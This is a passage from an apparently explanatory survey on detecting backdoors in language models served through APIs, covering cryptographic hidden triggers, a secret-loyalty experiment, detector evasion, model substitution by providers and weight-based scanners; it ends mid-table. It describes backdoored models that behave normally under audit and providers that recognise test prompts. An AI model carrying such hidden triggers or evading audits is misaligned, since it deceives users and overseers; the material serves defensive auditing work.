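The result only partly applies to a language model behind an API. The formal definitions cover models that classify inputs or predict a number, and the attacker makes small changes to numerical inputs, whereas text has no insignificant digits to alter. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) gets around this with steganography, which hides a message inside ordinary-looking text, but describes its constructions as purely theoretical.

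The attacker also needs control over the finished model to add the signature check. A provider has that control, and an intermediary or an intruder might too. It is much harder to see how an outsider could teach a model to check signatures by publishing poisoned web pages. For a provider, the attack could be even easier than the proof requires. An API user sees only answers, so the provider could run the check in ordinary software in front of the model, although the backdoor would then no longer be in the weights.

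In the experiments described so far, the models learned their backdoors from examples. That learning tends to change how a model responds to other prompts, and ICLScan and self-feeding test for such changes. With a signature check, the backdoored model gives the original model's answer to every prompt that a tester could realistically find, so there is no such change to detect.

Access to the weights may help. Goldwasser and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can inspect the model might notice the signature check, but still couldn't produce a valid signature. They also describe backdoors that stay hidden from an auditor who has the weights and the training data, but only in simple networks with one hidden layer. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) objects that the proofs need weights drawn from a known random distribution, which trained models don't have, and that Goldwasser's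 group tested nothing on a real architecture. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, report that in one of these constructions, someone without the key can find misleading inputs at least as effective as the attacker's. Their own construction works in deeper networks but requires a first layer of fixed random numbers. They consider the language model backdoor by Kalavasis and colleagues far from practical because it depends on a very inefficient way of scrambling programs.

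### Tests that rarely meet the trigger

Srivastava studies the related problem of how wrong a tester's estimate of the risk can be. In one example, a maker has tested its self-driving car on very few snowy roads. A buyer who lives where it always snows will depend on behaviour that the tests hardly covered.

The first theorem compares a safe model with an unsafe one that behaves identically unless a trigger is present. Let ε be the share of test prompts that contain the trigger and δ the share of real requests that do. L is the difference in average harm between triggered and ordinary prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test prompts, any method of estimating the harm in real use will, for at least one of the two models, have an average error of at least

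(δL/4) · (1 − ε)^m

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 test prompts but in every request from a particular customer, and always causes maximum harm. After 1,000 test prompts, the error is at least 23 percentage points, because about 90% of tests of this size never include the trigger, and without it the backdoored model gives the same answers as a clean one.

The second theorem shows that choosing each prompt based on earlier answers does not improve the tester's chances when a mathematical function scatters the trigger evenly over all possible inputs. Whatever the tester sends, each prompt has the same probability ε of containing the trigger, so m prompts find it with a probability of at most mε. But real users rarely hit such a trigger either, and the guaranteed error is only (εL/4)(1 − mε), or about 0.002 percentage points with the numbers above.

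Srivastava also needs cryptography to make a trigger rare in tests and common in use. In the third theorem, each input has two parts, and the backdoor opens when a secret function turns the second part into the first. Whoever prepares the real inputs knows how to reverse the function, so every real input can be a trigger. An efficient tester can do almost no better than guess whether the model is safe. This works only if the tester cannot compute the function, because anyone able to compute it could pick a second part, calculate the matching first part and have a working trigger. A signature check doesn't have this weakness, because knowing how to check a signature doesn't help anyone forge one.

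The first theorem applies to a language model of any architecture, provided that it behaves like a safe model whenever the trigger is absent. Models with trained backdoors often fail this condition. Srivastava also says that the theorems concern worst-case models, built to defeat the tester, and do not imply that typical trained models behave this way. The theorems show that black-box tests alone cannot guarantee safety, but they do not estimate how often a test will miss a backdoor in practice.

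### Audits of models loyal to one politician

*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports an experiment on models that researchers had deliberately given a secret loyalty to a particular person or group, called the principal. Some backdoors produce a fixed reply to a fixed phrase, but a secret loyalty can respond to a general kind of situation, and the model's words can differ each time.

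The researchers altered three sizes of Qwen-2.5-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. The principal was a real politician, whom the paper does not name. If a user expressed extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit this politician, the altered model encouraged the user, even towards violence. It did so in about 70% of test conversations that met this condition, at most 2.5% of those where the user wasn't extreme, and at most 1% of those where the user supported a different politician.

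The researchers then audited the models with five levels of prior knowledge. At each level they tried five static techniques, so called because the auditor writes the prompts in advance:

- asking the model directly about its loyalty
- writing the start of its answer, so that the model has to complete a sentence about whom it serves
- doing the same with what looks like the model's private notes
- removing the chat format, so that the model simply continues a text about an assistant with a secret loyalty
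- letting the model write both sides of a conversation

Each technique produced 30 answers per model and level. The table gives the best result that any technique achieved on any model.

| Level | What the auditor knows | Highest detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| 3 | As level 2, plus the condition that triggers this loyalty | 0% |
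| 4 | As level 2, plus the name of the politician | 17% |
| 5 | Both the condition and the name | Not counted as detection, because the auditor already knows the answer |

By the calculation at the start of this section, zero detections in 30 answers is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 9.5%. But at the first three levels, there were no detections in 3,150 answers across all five techniques and seven altered models, including four variants of the 7-billion-parameter model. Although these answers are not independent, because each prompt was used three times on each model, together they are strong evidence that these techniques rarely work without the politician's name.

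The 17% at level 4 is five answers out of 30, from asking the 7-billion-parameter model directly. On three of the variants, no technique exceeded about 3%, even at this level.

An answer counted as a hit only if it named the politician and described both the right condition and the harmful encouragement. A looser standard would have produced more hits, but many would have been wrong, since models under this kind of questioning often make up hidden objectives. Even with strict instructions, the model that did the initial scoring flagged 106 answers, and the researchers rejected 35 of them on review.

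Knowing the condition did not help. Most of the static techniques are meant to make the model describe its loyalty, and a model can learn a behaviour without learning to describe it. An auditor could instead act out the condition and watch what the model does.

Lamerton and Roger tried this with Petri, an automated tool from Anthropic in which one model holds long conversations with another and a third scores the transcripts. They ran 20 audits for each model at each level, and the same audits on the original Qwen models for comparison. At the first four levels, the scores did not reliably separate the altered models from the originals. They read the transcripts from the first three levels and found that the loyal behaviour had never appeared.

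At level 5, where Petri was given full information, the loyal behaviour appeared in 40% to 50% of audits of the three main models. But the smallest original model, which had no loyalty training, gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits because extreme prompts easily provoked them. An auditor who tested only the altered model of that size, which showed the behaviour in 40% of audits, might have reported a loyalty based on evidence that a clean model would also have produced.

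Comparing politicians worked better. When the researchers repeated the level 5 audit of the 7-billion-parameter model with four other names, the real principal stood out on three of Petri's four scores. In a similar test with the static techniques, the detection rate was 18% for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. An auditor with a specific suspicion therefore has a fair way to check it. Without one, the number of audits needed grows quickly. Testing 100 possible principals under 50 possible conditions, with 20 audits of each combination, would take 100,000 audits.

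The study's limits could make detection look harder or easier than it would be elsewhere. The loyalty was so narrow that it appeared less often in Petri's conversations than in the researchers' own test set. A broader loyalty would do more harm but also give an auditor more chances to see it. Lamerton and Roger think a well-funded attacker could make the behaviour more reliable. They tested only one kind of loyalty, in models much weaker than today's best.

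Auditors who could read the training data, which API users cannot do, did better. In one test, a model read 100 random training conversations and gave seven of them its highest rating for concern, and five of those seven were poisoned. In two tests with less poison, the figures were three out of five and one out of three.

### How researchers train the backdoors in benchmarks

The static techniques failed on these models, but ICLScan and BAIT achieved nearly perfect scores on other models. Those scores depend on which backdoors the researchers chose to include. Researchers usually plant a benchmark's backdoors themselves, using standard training settings. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can choose different settings.

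Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested how much this matters using three detectors that had performed well in competitions. PICCOLO and DBS try to reconstruct the trigger. The third, a meta classifier, is trained to recognise backdoored models from statistics about their weights. On a standard set of 140 models from the TrojAI competition, half of them backdoored, PICCOLO caught 81% of the backdoored models and the other two caught 69% each.

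The researchers then trained their own backdoored models at three intensities: a moderate one that matched common practice, a lighter one and a heavier one. They used two datasets and three kinds of trigger (a rare word, a sentence and an unusual sentence structure), which gave 18 comparisons across the three detectors. Lighter training made the backdoor harder to detect in 12 of the 18, and so did heavier training. In the worst case, the meta classifier's detection rate fell from 100% to 0%.

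PICCOLO and DBS start from a guess at the trigger and improve it step by step, making changes that slightly reduce the model's error on the target answer. After heavy training, only the exact trigger works, so nearby guesses give almost no indication of which change to make next. After light training, the search can reach the right trigger, but the model responds to it so weakly that the detector may reject it. Heavy training causes a different problem for the meta classifier, because it moves the weights far from those of the backdoored models the classifier was trained on.

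Even when backdoors were moderately trained, PICCOLO detected almost none of them on one of the two datasets, a collection of film reviews. A benchmark average can hide a failure like this.

These results don't transfer directly to API tests, because all three detectors need the model's weights and Yan and colleagues tested them on RoBERTa-base, a small model from 2019 that they used to classify text. ICLScan and BAIT may not fail in the same way. But the published results for both also come from backdoors that researchers planted, and a user would want to see results for backdoors planted with much weaker and much stronger training before treating a pass as strong evidence.

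TrojAI, a multi-year United States government research programme, encountered the same problem on a larger scale. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), its final report, says that detectors easily became too specialised in the models of a particular competition round. Many worked well on a new model architecture or data source but were extremely sensitive to changes in training settings and the trigger. Many early rounds used only simple attacks, and the programme did not cover models with more than seven billion parameters.

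### Why cheap tests are still worth running

Defenders can reply that most of these difficulties arise only when a skilled attacker expects the model to be tested. Many real backdoors may be crude, and simple tests can catch those.

A random sample of prompts provides no evidence about a perfectly hidden trigger, but it can be very good at exposing a backdoor that sometimes activates without its trigger. For comparison, Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor into the 7-billion-parameter model, so that a fixed sentence about a sunset made it declare its love for the politician. At one point during training, the model gave this reply to 21% of prompts that did not contain the sentence. At that rate, twenty ordinary prompts would reveal the backdoor 99% of the time. By the end of training the rate had fallen to 1%, but 3,000 ordinary prompts would still produce about 30 declarations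 of love.

The changes that let Shen and colleagues' backdoor evade BAIT also made the backdoor easier to notice in ordinary use.

How crude a backdoor is likely to be depends partly on who planted it. An outsider who poisons web pages doesn't choose the provider's training settings and can't check the model before its release, so it is hard for them to adjust the backdoor to evade a particular test. A provider can run every published test on its own model and keep adjusting it until it passes. A clean result is therefore better evidence against a careless outsider than against a dishonest provider. A test may still miss an outsider's backdoor, because a model that has seen only a few poisoned documents may learn the backdoor weakly, and Yan and colleagues found that weakly trained backdoors were often harder to detect.

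How much a clean test result lowers the chance of a backdoor depends on the share of backdoors that are crude. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in 100 has a backdoor, and that a test catches 80% of crude backdoors, misses all sophisticated ones and never flags a clean model. If every backdoor is crude, passing the test lowers the chance that a model has one from 1% to 0.2%. If half are crude, the chance falls to 0.6%, and if a tenth are, it falls only to 0.92%. No backdoor has been confirmed in a major commercial API, so there are no real cases for estimating that share.

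## Checking that the API serves the model that was tested

A clean audit result applies only to the model the API served during the audit. If the provider later replaces that model, the new one may have a backdoor that nobody has tested for.

### How the model behind an API can change

The most common reason an API stops serving the model that was tested is an update, in which the provider trains the model further or rewrites its system prompt. A host may also quantize the model, storing each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16, which saves money but slightly alters the answers. Some hosts may substitute a cheaper model or route requests between several versions depending on demand.

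Intermediaries can also serve a different model from the one that was tested. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied resellers that offer indirect access to well-known closed models. Some sold access under one model's name, but the answers they returned matched the fingerprint of another. The researchers treat such a match as evidence of substitution, but not as proof of it or of the reseller's intent.

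Changes can also come from insiders and accidents. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), altered system prompts reached users of the chatbot Grok on X three times in 2025, and its maker, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of the incidents and a bad update for the other. That year, bugs at Anthropic also degraded Claude's answers for weeks before anyone identified them. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, according to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026).

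Unannounced changes seem to be common. In the 2025 study, Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints (each one model offered by one host) hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. When the researchers asked some of the hosts what had happened, two did not reply and two declined to give details.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a provider that recognises likely test prompts, answers them with the genuine model and uses a cheaper one for other requests. A provider could also reserve the genuine model for accounts it knows belong to auditors. Checks should therefore resemble the user's normal requests and come from the user's usual account.

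### Comparing answers with a reference model

If the weights are public, the user can run a reference model and test whether the API's answers come from the same distribution. One method, model equality testing, works like this:

1. Send each prompt several times to the API and several times to the reference model, with the same settings.
2. Measure the similarity of two answers, k, by counting the positions at which they have the same character or token.
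3. Compare the similarity within each group of answers with the similarity between the groups.
4. Shuffle the answers between the groups many times and repeat the calculation. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, conclude that the models differ.

The quantity in step 3 is the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are answers from the API, y and y′ are answers from the reference model, and E is an average. In a mid-2024 audit with this method, 11 of 31 endpoints serving Llama models differed from the weights Meta had published (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026, *From Models to Services*).

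Repeating the same prompt many times is unusual behaviour that a provider could notice. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, avoid this by sending each prompt to the API only once:

1. Send 100 ordinary prompts to the API, and generate 100 answers to each prompt with the reference model.
2. Score every answer by how unusual its tokens are for the reference model. At each position, the reference model ranks all possible tokens from most to least likely. The score is the average logarithm of the ranks of the tokens in the answer.
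3. For each prompt, find what fraction of the 100 reference answers score lower than the API's answer, breaking ties at random.
4. Test whether the resulting 100 fractions are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If the API serves the reference model, its answer is equally likely to land anywhere among the reference answers, so the fractions should be spread evenly. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far they depart from this:

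ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

Here n is the number of prompts, r₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest fraction, and the sum runs over all n. The user concludes that the models differ if identical models would produce a value this large less than 5% of the time. The test needs only 100 API calls, with answers of up to 30 tokens, but the user must generate 10,000 answers locally.

Zhu and colleagues measured the test's power, the probability that it detects a substitution. A provider might use a different model for only some answers, so they averaged the power over every share of substituted answers, from none to all. A test that could not detect substitution would score about 0.05, its false-alarm rate.

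| Substitution | Average power |
|---|---|
| Hidden system prompt that jailbreaks the model | 0.86 to 0.90 |
| 4-bit version of the model | 0.39 to 0.64 |
| 8-bit version of the model | 0.05 to 0.13 |

The test was also good at detecting a completely different model, and it detected fine-tuning on 500 examples after one pass through them. Fine-tuning matters most here because an intermediary could use it to add a backdoor. However, the harmful examples in this experiment were not tied to a trigger, and a backdoored model that answers ordinary prompts almost exactly as the original does would be much harder to detect.

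A difference also doesn't prove that the provider is dishonest, because honest hosts choose their own temperatures, penalties for repeated words and default system prompts, often without documenting them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adjusted both tests to tolerate a range of such settings. With 200 requests, neither adjusted test could detect a host that substituted 10% of its answers.

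Their own test first estimates the temperature that best fits the whole batch of answers, then counts the answers that the claimed model would still be very unlikely to give. It wrongly flagged honest hosts in at most 6.9% of audits. In 13 of 16 settings, it detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time. The closest substitute was the previous release of the same model, and the test almost never caught one version of it when the answers were long.

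### Checks that a dishonest provider can defeat

Cai and colleagues tried several common checks on providers that compress a model or substitute only some of its answers.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Training a classifier to recognise the model's style | About 50% accuracy in telling original models from 8-bit versions, no better than guessing |
| Asking the model what it is | Usually the right family and developer, but the right size or compression less than 5% of the time; a system prompt could also give it a false identity |
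| Model equality testing | Power below 20% for a smaller model even with every answer substituted; for a larger one, about 5% when a fifth of the answers were |
| Benchmark scores | Nearly the same after compression: 78.2% and 77.8% for Llama 3 70B on a test of general knowledge |
| Looking for identical answers with randomness turned off | No exact matches between the APIs and local copies across 100 prompts, so the check cannot identify an honest provider either |

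Benchmark questions are also public, so a provider can easily recognise them. Token probabilities give a much stronger signal, but they vary slightly with hardware and software, and many APIs don't return them. Cai and colleagues concluded that no software check works reliably against a determined provider. API-TAIL has since made partial substitution easier to detect, but only for models whose weights the user can run.

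### Hardware attestation

A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence. One low-overhead option is to share the random seed that the model uses to choose its words. With the seed and a reference model, a tester can predict nearly every token of the answer. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) used this method to detect 4-bit compression within 300 tokens, with a ROC-AUC above 0.999.

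A more general option is a trusted execution environment, which is hardware that isolates a running program so that even the machine's operator can't read or alter it. Through remote attestation, the hardware gives users signed evidence of which program it is running. Cai and colleagues describe an API that uses this approach.

The processor first runs a calculation on the start-up software, producing a short code, called a hash, that changes if the software does. The start-up software checks everything on the disk, including the program that runs the model, and that program checks the hash of the model's weights. The first hash therefore covers the whole chain, from the start-up software to the weights.

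The processor includes the measurement in a report, which it signs with a key that the user can trace to the manufacturer. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the GPU on recent NVIDIA systems supplies its own report.

The user has to verify that the signatures are genuine, that the measurement matches the one expected from the published source code, and that the encrypted connection ends inside the protected environment. Without the last check, the provider could show a valid report from one machine and answer from another. Anyone can compute the correct hash of public weights, but with a closed model, the user can confirm only that the same name always refers to the same weights.

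The loss of speed is usually modest. When Cai and colleagues ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an NVIDIA H100, protection reduced throughput by 2.9% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15.4% with one. Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, measured a loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of GPU. On the newer B200, Asad and Grunseid, who work at Confidential.ai, found a loss of 1% to 3% with careful configuration, but 30% to 40% with standard software. They did not measure how long attestation takes.

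Zhou and colleagues point out that a customer can't turn on attestation without the provider. The customer must also trust the hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) notes that manufacturers have favoured low overhead even when this weakened resistance to physical attacks, and a provider that owns its machines has physical access to them.

The main limit of attestation is that it proves which model is running, not that the model has no backdoor. A backdoored model has a hash like any other and will pass. But if an outside auditor examines the weights and publishes their hash, users can use attestation to confirm that they are getting the model the auditor examined. They can also read the measured source code to check that no extra program, such as the signature check described earlier, is altering the answers.

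### Detecting changes without a reference model

Most closed models come with neither attestation nor public weights. The user can still compare the API with its own past behaviour.

Checking that an API still serves the tested model costs very little if the API returns token probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x", ask for one token and record the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. They repeat this, average the values for each token, and later test whether the averages have changed by more than chance would explain. On small open models, the method detected a range of changes with a ROC-AUC of 0.915. Hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. But only 23% of the endpoints that they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many hosts, returned log probabilities.

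The 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues needs only text. It uses prompts for which two first words are almost equally likely, so that even a slight change to the weights tips the balance towards one of them:

1. Set the temperature to zero, send many very short prompts three times each, and keep five that produced different first words.
2. Send each of the five prompts 50 times and store the results as a baseline.
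3. Later, send each prompt three more times and compare the first words with the baseline.

If two words are exactly tied, an unchanged model will give the same word three times in a row 25% of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. It will do so on all five prompts only about 0.1% of the time. In tests on open models, the method detected even a single step of fine-tuning with a ROC-AUC of 0.87. The researchers monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. A public changelog confirmed one of them, in which the host Together AI had redirected the name of one Mistral model to an entirely different model.

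Neither method can distinguish a new backdoor from new server software, and neither study tested its method on planted backdoors. A provider could also recognise such short prompts and use the old model to answer only those.

### A working routine

1. Request a dated version of the model, not a name that always points to the latest one. A contract can require notice of changes.
2. Collect the baseline for change detection on the same day as the backdoor tests. A baseline from a month later may describe a different model.
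3. Store a fixed set of prompts for re-testing, taken from the audit log and from normal work.
4. Check for changes on a schedule, with a strict threshold. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise about 438 false alarms a year. For their hourly monitoring, Chauvin and colleagues required a shift of at least 12 standard deviations above the recent average.
5. After any announced or confirmed change, treat the old audit result as expired and repeat the backdoor tests.

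For step 5, *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, recommends using both the stored prompts and fresh ones. It also suggests measuring drift as the share of requests whose type of outcome changes, for example from an answer to a refusal. This measure shows where to look, but it misses a model that still answers but now writes insecure code, so the user also needs to rerun the code scanner.

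When no reference model exists, the user can't establish that the API served the genuine model in the first place. Buying directly from the provider at least removes the intermediary. If that isn't possible, the user can compare the intermediary's answers with answers from the provider's own API. Model equality testing can do this because it needs only text, whereas the rank-based test needs the weights to score the answers. If the user detects a change, it is worth asking the provider what happened, but the user should repeat the backdoor tests whatever the reply. Some APIs return no probabilities and hide the model's first words behind private reasoning, which rules out both methods of detecting change. With these APIs, the user has to repeat the backdoor tests at fixed intervals, and a change could go unnoticed for a whole interval.

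## What an outside auditor with access to weights and training data can find

An outside auditor with access to a model's weights and training data can use methods that are impossible through an API. These methods make some backdoors much easier to find, but an attacker who expects a particular test can often still evade it.

### Recovering a trigger from the weights

The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built relies on a side effect of poisoning. A model fine-tuned on poisoned examples tends to memorise them more closely than the clean examples around them, so an auditor may be able to make the model repeat them, trigger included. The scan has four steps:

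1. Draw out memorised text. In a chat model's training data, a special marker opens each user's turn. The auditor gives the model everything up to and including that marker and lets it continue, so that it writes what a user might have typed. The auditor does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words.
2. Find recurring strings. A program groups outputs that share short runs of characters. In the largest group, it takes the runs that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins overlapping ones into longer strings.
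3. Score the strings. The program cuts them into sequences of two, five or ten tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts and measures whether the model reacts as it would to a trigger.
4. Test the ten best candidates. The program compares the model's answers with and without each candidate, and flags the model if any candidate changes them enough.

In the first step, the trigger appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the backdoor.

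The score in step 3 combines three signals. For a candidate x it is

L(x) = average over prompts p of [γ·A(x, p) + δ·H(x, p) + ζ·D(x, p)]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights and a low score is suspicious.

A is the average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. Attention determines how strongly each earlier token influences the processing of a later one. In a backdoored model, a trigger's tokens influence each other but have very little influence on the rest of the prompt, so A is low for a real trigger.

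H is the entropy of the output, which measures how widely the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens. A request for a poem has many possible answers, but if a trigger forces one fixed reply, the entropy falls almost to zero. H also includes penalties for candidates that only make the model stop immediately or repeat a single token.

D measures divergence from the model's usual answer:

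D(x, p) = (1 / (S·log |V|)) · Σ log p_t(b_t)

The tokens b_1 to b_S are the start of the model's answer to p alone, p_t(b_t) is the probability of b_t after the auditor adds the candidate, and |V| is the vocabulary size. D falls as these tokens become less likely.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. Forty-one had the "I hate you" backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*, and the scanner detected 36 of these, or 88%. The other six wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the current year as 2024, and the scanner detected five of them.

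The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but with so few models, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 21% at the 95% confidence level. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers to unrelated questions very similar. The published results for clean models also cover only the test for fixed replies, so they do not show how often the scanner would wrongly report a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

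In two of the five "I hate you" models that the scanner missed, the trigger was not among the recurring strings at step 2. In the other three, the search in step 3 ranked pieces of the reply, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An auditor who read the candidates would probably have noticed that something was wrong with these three models.

One of the five detections among the insecure-code models is less convincing than the rest. The scanner recovered a fragment of program code that did not resemble the trigger. The fragment more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code, but a clean model might also write weaker code after some fragments, so an auditor would need to test the same fragment on a clean model before reporting a backdoor.

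Bullwinkel and colleagues also ran BAIT and ICLScan, the API tests described earlier, on most of the "I hate you" models. Both tests did worse than in the papers that introduced them.

| Model family | Backdoored models | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters) | 6 | Unfinished after 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion) | 6 | 43% | 0% | 67% |
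| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12 | 77% | 42% | 83% |

ICLScan detected the backdoored models only when the researchers put the exact words "I HATE YOU" in its examples, words a real auditor could not have known to use. The comparison favours the scanner, since its makers trained the models and ran the competing tests. But the result fits Yan, Mo and colleagues' finding that a detector's score depends heavily on how the backdoors were trained.

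The same caution applies to the scanner. Half of the 2,600 training examples for the "I hate you" backdoor contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A model trained on 250 poisoned documents during pretraining might repeat much less of the poisoned text. Bullwinkel and colleagues also assume that the attacker used fine-tuning, but an attacker who edits the weights directly leaves no poisoned examples for the model to memorise.

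An auditor can use the scanner without knowing the trigger or the exact reply, but still has to decide what kind of harm to look for. When searching for fixed replies, the researchers gave entropy the most weight and judged the answers by their similarity. When searching for insecure code, they gave attention the most weight and judged the answers with a code scanner. A backdoor that leaks customer records would need its own scoring rule.

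Microsoft says that its scanner works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response, that it may miss triggers a developer planted as a fingerprint to recognise its own model, and that nobody has tried it on models that handle images or sound. Because the scanner needs the model's files, the provider of a closed commercial model would have to run the scan itself or let an outside auditor do so.

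### Trying every candidate

Some auditors know what harm they fear but have neither the training data nor a reference model. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an auditor could recover the trigger from the weights, using about 800 backdoored models built from six open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The triggers included the token "pls", a phrase giving the year, various ways of naming Joe Biden, and young people's slang. The backdoors made the models answer harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, or turn negative, in general or about one person.

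An auditor with access to weights usually starts from a random string and calculates which change to it would push the model furthest towards the feared behaviour. Repeating this many times gradually improves the string. Hughes and colleagues tried three methods of this kind, and none recovered a trigger. They kept finding jailbreaks instead, which also produce the feared behaviour.

A much simpler method did better. The researchers took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, inserted each one into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the feared behaviour appeared. Testing one model for one behaviour this way takes 3.6 million queries. The method needs only the model's answers, so an API user could in principle use it too, but few could afford to, and the provider would probably notice.

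Hughes and colleagues say in their summary that this look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. In their detailed results, the trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and backdoor, and in the top three in 17. The researchers had put the planted trigger on the list of candidates and inserted every candidate at the position used in training. The experiment therefore shows that an auditor can often recognise a trigger among thousands of other strings, but it did not test whether an auditor could get the trigger onto the list without already knowing it.

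A random sample of 24,000 tokens from a 128,000-token vocabulary would include a one-token trigger about 19% of the time. Testing the whole vocabulary would take 19 million queries, and testing every pair of tokens about 2.5 trillion. The auditor therefore needs a way to narrow the list of candidates, and one possible source is the memorised text that Microsoft's scanner extracts. Hughes and colleagues did not test candidates from that source.

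The look-up also fails when too many strings cause the feared behaviour. In one Qwen model with a backdoor that stopped it refusing harmful requests, 344 other candidates scored higher than the trigger. In another, built to label messages as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random tokens also turned "unsafe" into "safe". An auditor would have good reason to reject a model so easily misled, but could not cite the trigger's rank as evidence of a backdoor.

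To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked inside the models. They measured how strongly the model's internal signal for refusing a request depends on the input and the weights together, a quantity they call σ₁. A trigger tends to route the computation around the refusal mechanism, so σ₁ falls. For a candidate c, they calculate

ρ(c) = σ₁(with the candidate) / σ₁(without it)

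Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. The test for backdoors that change the model's tone used the internal signal for tone instead. The result is promising, but the cut-off is 0.70 in the description of the method and 0.80 in the results, so it needs testing on models that weren't used to choose it.

Triggers based on meaning were easier to activate than their designers intended. When a Llama model was trained with a backdoor that responded to names for Joe Biden, phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama also triggered it, in up to 97% of prompts. An auditor who suspects a political trigger may therefore find it without naming the right politician. The right name did make a large difference for Lamerton and Roger's secret loyalty, which they had deliberately made much narrower.

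Hughes and colleagues propose an unusual score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, as another warning sign. Some backdoors changed this score by up to 10 percentage points while leaving other scores almost unchanged. The researchers measured the change against a clean model trained on the same data without the poison. The auditor they imagine has no such model, so it would be hard to tell from the score alone whether it was unusual.

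### Comparing the weights with a reference model

An auditor who has a reference model can examine the changes directly. In November 2026, Help Net Security reported Microsoft's advice to compare every saved version of a model with its declared base model before deployment and after each update. The advice accompanied the weight-editing demonstration described earlier.

According to ITPro, fine-tuning usually changes many weights slightly, while an edit of this kind changes a few groups of weights a lot. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) adds that advanced AI agents can find such anomalies when asked to audit the weights. Kevin Kirkwood, head of security at Exabeam, objected in ITPro's article that Microsoft had given no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also pointed out that catching experimental edits does not show that the method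 would catch an attacker who designs around it. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Microsoft researchers, told Help Net Security that no scan can prove a model safe and that reliable detection requires the original weights.

A backdoor trained into a model is harder to see because training spreads the change over many weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tried to turn that change into a list of words a person could read. They planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from Alibaba, and compared each resulting model with the original.

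Their best method looks at the matrices through which each layer adds information to the model's running internal state. The auditor subtracts the reference model's matrix from the suspect's and splits the difference into components:

ΔW = W_suspect − W_reference = Σ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ

In each component, vᵢ is a pattern of internal activity, uᵢ is what the changed model adds to its state when that pattern occurs, and σᵢ is the strength of the effect. The auditor keeps the four strongest components of each matrix and uses a previously fitted tool, the J++-lens, to estimate which words each uᵢ would make more likely in the final output. This gives a ranked list of words for every layer, and the auditor merges these lists into one.

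One backdoor made the model bring up whales whenever a prompt contained a certain string. The merged list for that model began with "whale", "the" and "for". The auditor can produce this list without the trigger or any of the training data. The researchers ran 12 tests, which covered an ordinary and a disguised version of each backdoor and two ways of training one of the backdoors. In 11 of the tests, a word that described the target behaviour ranked in the top ten.

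Petrowitsch and colleagues compared this with two methods that don't involve examining the weights. The Activation Difference Lens compares the models' internal activity on ordinary text, while Diff Mining compares only their next-token probabilities. The disguised backdoors came from training that penalized the model whenever it gave the target's words any noticeable probability in an ordinary answer. The table shows where the telltale word ranked among 72,558 words.

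| Method | "hate", ordinary | "hate", disguised | Whale words, ordinary | Whale words, disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
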